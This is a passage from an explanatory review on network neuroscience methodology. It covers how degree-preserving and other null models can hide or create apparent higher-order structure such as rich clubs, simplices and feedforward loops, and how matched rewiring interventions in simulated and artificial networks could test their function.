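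The test used networks of 112 regions in the mouse and 49 in the fruit fly. Random networks generated by simulated annealing matched both features closely and reproduced all four known rich clubs. In the median random network, the total weight of the default-mode club's connections was 1.04 times its real value. Rubinov argues that the modules cannot absorb all the hubs' strong connections without exceeding their fixed totals, so the hubs have to connect strongly to one another.

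The exact match depends on the sampling method. A method that fixes the totals only on average gave a ratio of 1.45 for the same club, which would make the real club weaker than expected. Under either method, the real club is no stronger than expected. Random networks that fixed wiring cost instead, with or without each region's total weight, had no such rich clubs, so the result depends on which properties are fixed as well as how many.

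In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov estimates that 56% of the studies evaluated had at least one test in which a known feature could explain the supposed discovery. In a toy network that illustrates this, the "controllable core", a group of regions that takes little stimulation to activate, scored 3.02, compared with a median of 2.72 in random networks that preserved only each region's connectivity (p < 0.01). When the random networks also preserved the modules, their median rose to 3.00 and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.36).

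Even this argument does not support fixing every measurable feature, because Rubinov's benchmark models include only features already known to be important.

### When the control removes the effect

In an earlier example, unequal degrees alone raised the expected number of triangles from about 1,330 to 4,610. If training and pruning had made an artificial network's degrees unequal in this way, they would have added about 3,280 triangles, but a comparison with a degree-preserving control would show no excess.

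*Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity undergirds efficient, robust, and reliable neural codes* reports that theoretical networks optimised to store as many patterns as possible have an excess of reciprocal connections and higher-order motifs, which their wide range of out-degrees can explain. A control that fixed the degrees would therefore hide a result of the optimisation. The real connectomes in the same study, however, still have an excess of simplices compared with degree controls.

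Controlling for distance can raise the same problem. *The Wiring Economy Principle* is subtitled "Connectivity Determines Anatomy in the Human Brain." If evolution placed regions close together because they needed many connections, the control removes part of what evolution produced.

Knowing which property came first would help resolve the dispute. Rubinov notes that a benchmark test can show whether a feature is redundant, but that it can't show what caused the feature unless researchers also know the order of events. Engineers usually choose an artificial network's layers before training, so a control for the effects of training should preserve them. The degrees in a pruned network emerge during training and pruning, so a study of what training does should report results both with the degrees held fixed and without. In the triangle example, the looser control measures the whole change,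 and the stricter one shows that it came entirely through the degrees.

### Excess without function, and function without excess

Rubinov uses heart sounds to show why a significant result does not imply a function. A beating heart is louder than a still one, so a test against silence will always be significant. But the sounds are by-products of turbulent blood flow and do not help the heart pump. An excess of cliques could likewise be a by-product of how neurons grow. Over-representation alone therefore cannot establish that a motif has a function, although *Interpreting the Entire Connectivity of Individual Neurons in Micropatterned Neural Culture* describes a common belief that over-represented motifs have functional significance.

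A small network of hubs shows that the reverse inference also fails. Four hubs, A, B, C and D, each connect to every later hub and to the same 20 other neurons, which send no connections. The hubs therefore have out-degrees of 23, 22, 21 and 20 and form a directed simplex. Only one network has these in-degrees and out-degrees, so every degree-preserving random network is identical to the original, and the number of simplices cannot be unusual.

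The simplex carries signals in the same way whether the degrees or something else produced it. Suppose each connection transmits half the time, and one incoming signal is enough to make a neuron fire. If A fires, each of the 20 other neurons fires with a probability of 82%, because the signal can also reach it through B, C and D. Without the six connections among the hubs, only A's direct connection would remain, and the probability would fall to 50%.

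Chains of neurons are a less artificial example. *Identifying the impact of local connectivity patterns on dynamics in excitatory-inhibitory networks* (2024) shows that chain motifs alone can make a circuit respond paradoxically, so that extra input to inhibitory neurons reduces their activity. But the degrees fix the number of two-step chains (including those that return to their starting point), so comparing a circuit with degree-preserving controls cannot reveal an excess of them, even when they change how the circuit behaves.

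A by-product can also acquire a function later. Rubinov suggests that the default-mode rich club arose from the arrangement of hubs and modules, and then gained a role in higher cognition during human evolution.

### Activity and simplices in mouse cortex

The MICrONS dataset can be used to study function more directly because it includes activity recordings from some of the mapped neurons. In *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome*, Reimann and colleagues used recordings made while the mouse watched visual stimuli. They grouped connections by the dimension of the largest simplex each belongs to, then measured the correlation between the two connected neurons' activity. Connected pairs were more correlated than unconnected pairs on average, and the correlation rose with the dimension of that simplex.

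Egas Santander and colleagues also found that individual neurons in higher-dimensional simplices followed the activity of the whole population more closely, especially neurons in the last position. The mouse recordings covered only about 243 of the 9,619 neurons per session, but the simulated rat circuit showed the same trend with every neuron recorded.

These results link simplices with activity, which comparing simplex counts cannot do, but they do not establish the cause. Two neurons in a large simplex often share many inputs, which can make them fire together. They may also have more connections than other neurons or lie closer together. Activity could also affect the simplices, if neurons that fire together become more likely to connect. Comparing pairs with similar degrees and distances but different simplex dimensions would rule out two of these explanations.

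The evidence about reliability is less clear. A reliable neuron responds similarly each time the animal sees the same stimulus. In both the mouse and the simulated circuit, reliability rose with simplex dimension, although the trends within individual layers were inconclusive in the mouse. Across all neurons, reliability had a negligible correlation with the complexity of a neuron's neighbourhood. Egas Santander and colleagues therefore compared the centres of the 100 most and 100 least complex neighbourhoods, and found a significant difference in reliability. The centres of the complex neighbourhoods were more reliable according to the paper's text, but less reliable according to the figure legend.

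### Rewiring a simulated rat circuit

Egas Santander and colleagues tested whether wiring affects reliability by changing only the connections between excitatory neurons in the central column of the rat model, then simulating its activity again. They presented eight stimulus patterns ten times each and repeated the whole sequence with ten random seeds. They smoothed each neuron's spikes over time, subtracted the mean and measured how similar its responses were across repetitions.

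| Manipulation | What changed | What stayed fixed | Mean reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler wiring, five versions | Virtually all connections, redrawn at random or by rules based on distance and position | Number of connections, to within 0.1% | Lower |
| Fewer reciprocal connections, four versions | One direction deleted from selected reciprocal pairs in large simplices, or from all reciprocal pairs | All other connections | Lower |
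| More reciprocal connections, five versions | Missing directions added in simplices, to reach about 2 to 8 times the original number of reciprocal connections | All existing connections | Higher |
| More large simplices, six versions | 100,000 to 670,000 connections moved to neurons that already belonged to many large simplices | Number of connections | Higher |

Most changes in mean reliability were statistically significant, but even an extreme increase in the number of simplices raised it by less than 1%. The tests also treated the column's 26,567 excitatory neurons as separate observations, although they interact in the same circuit, so very small changes could give low p-values. Egas Santander and colleagues conclude that large simplices do not increase reliability on their own but accompany some other structural effect that does.

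The share of rewired connections strongly affected the size of the change, but their location mattered too. Adding reciprocal connections within simplices had a stronger effect than moving a similar number of connections to create more large simplices. In the most extreme version, with eight times as many reciprocal connections, the circuit switched from asynchronous to synchronous firing. Adding the same number of connections at random increased activity and reliability only moderately, so the number of added connections alone cannot explain the effect.

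None of the manipulations separated the effect of simplices from that of degrees. Uniformly random wiring removes the hubs along with most large simplices. The manipulation that adds large simplices probably raises the hubs' degrees further, because it favours neurons that already belong to many simplices, and these tend to be hubs. The changes in reliability could therefore come from simplices, degrees or both.

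The researchers also compared the coding efficiency of neighbourhoods within the original circuit, but they did not measure it after each manipulation. They defined efficiency as the number of independent patterns needed to explain 90% of a neighbourhood's activity, divided by its number of neurons. A hundred uncorrelated neurons need 90 patterns, for an efficiency of 0.90. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, one shared pattern explains about half the activity and the group needs only 80 patterns, for an efficiency of 0.80.

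Efficiency was lower in more complex neighbourhoods and in those whose central neurons followed the whole population closely. These findings overlap, because neurons that all follow the population also correlate with one another. A classification test provided more independent evidence. The researchers used a simple classifier to identify which of the eight stimuli the circuit had received, based on the activity of 50 neighbourhoods. When they drew these neighbourhoods from the least complex 1%, accuracy was similar or better with fewer neurons. However, accuracy was poor and did not improve for 9 of the 32 network measures they tried as classifier inputs.

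### Coherent and incoherent loops in artificial networks

In artificial networks, researchers can build a motif directly and test what it does. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks*, analysed 882,000 three-unit motifs, mainly to compare coherent and incoherent feedforward loops. The direct and indirect routes push the output in the same direction in a coherent loop and in opposite directions in an incoherent one.

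Incoherent loops could represent a wider range of functions and were numerically more stable. Coherent loops favoured regions where a small change in the input greatly changes the output. The researchers ran 97,240 training experiments on networks with fixed wiring, and networks of coherent loops again learned these steep regions first. Networks with more incoherent loops were better at resisting noise, which can mislead a network early in training. They were also more robust to disturbances after training, in tasks ranging from reinforcement learning to biological, chemical and medical applications.

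Coherent and incoherent loops have the same three connections, so neither density nor degree can explain a difference between them. A coherent loop has zero or two negative weights, while an incoherent loop has one or three, so two individual loops of different kinds never have the same number. Both kinds average 1.5 negative weights, however, if all sign patterns are equally common. The study's other control, the collider, omits the connection between the two input units, so comparing a loop with a collider changes the number of connections as well as the motif.

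Zhang explains in *A 1,805-day exploration revealing how network structure shapes artificial neural networks* that the project began with networks whose wiring had evolved. These offered little control over individual motifs, so the team built a separate collection of motifs. Comparisons between isolated loops are easier to interpret than comparisons between evolved networks, which may differ in many other ways.

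The advantage of incoherent loops may not extend to other systems. In the simulated gene networks of *How is gene-regulatory evolution affected by cell-to-cell variability?* (2026), 50.4% of feedforward loops were coherent before evolution, 51.9% after evolution without noise, and 71.6% after evolution with noise. Selection for coping with noise thus favoured coherent loops. The gene model limits all values to between −1 and 1, which may remove some of the numerical advantage of incoherent loops.

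### What a matched intervention requires

A matched intervention changes the higher-order pattern, keeps the lower-order statistics fixed and measures what the network does. For simplices in a simulated circuit, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Use double edge swaps to reduce the number of simplices, but accept only swaps that keep connection lengths similar and preserve each neuron's number of reciprocal partners.
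2. In a second copy, rewire as many connections under the same restrictions, but keep the simplex count close to the original.
3. Give both copies the same cell properties, the same distribution of connection strengths and the same stimuli, then compare reliability, coding or performance on a task.
4. Repeat this with many independently rewired pairs, and treat each pair of networks as one observation.

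Without the second copy, a drop in reliability might be due only to the number of connections moved, since rewiring can change activity regardless of which motifs it affects.

Some brain-network studies already combine a null model with a measure of activity. *FDTest* compares a simulated brain with rewired versions that preserve each region's total incoming and outgoing weights, and keeps the regions' frequencies and noise levels identical. *Contributions of network structure, chemoarchitecture and diagnostic categories* calculates the energy needed to switch between cognitive states in the real network, 500 degree-preserving random networks and 500 networks from its combined degree-and-distance control. *Dynamical models to evaluate structure–function relationships in network neuroscience* (2022) recommends testing null hypotheses with models of activity more generally.

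These comparisons can show that something beyond the fixed properties affects activity, but they cannot attribute the effect to a particular motif, because the rewiring changes many patterns at once. Even a targeted intervention may change more than one pattern. With fixed degrees, removing a triangle from an undirected network creates three open paths, so an effect could come from either change. In the network of four hubs, no matched intervention is possible, because no other network has the same degrees.

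In artificial networks, researchers must also decide whether to retrain after rewiring. Retraining with a shuffled pruning mask, for example, tests whether a network can learn equally well with different connections. Measuring performance immediately after rewiring tests whether the trained network relies on the original pattern. If performance drops after rewiring but recovers fully with retraining, the trained network relied on the pattern even though the task does not require it.
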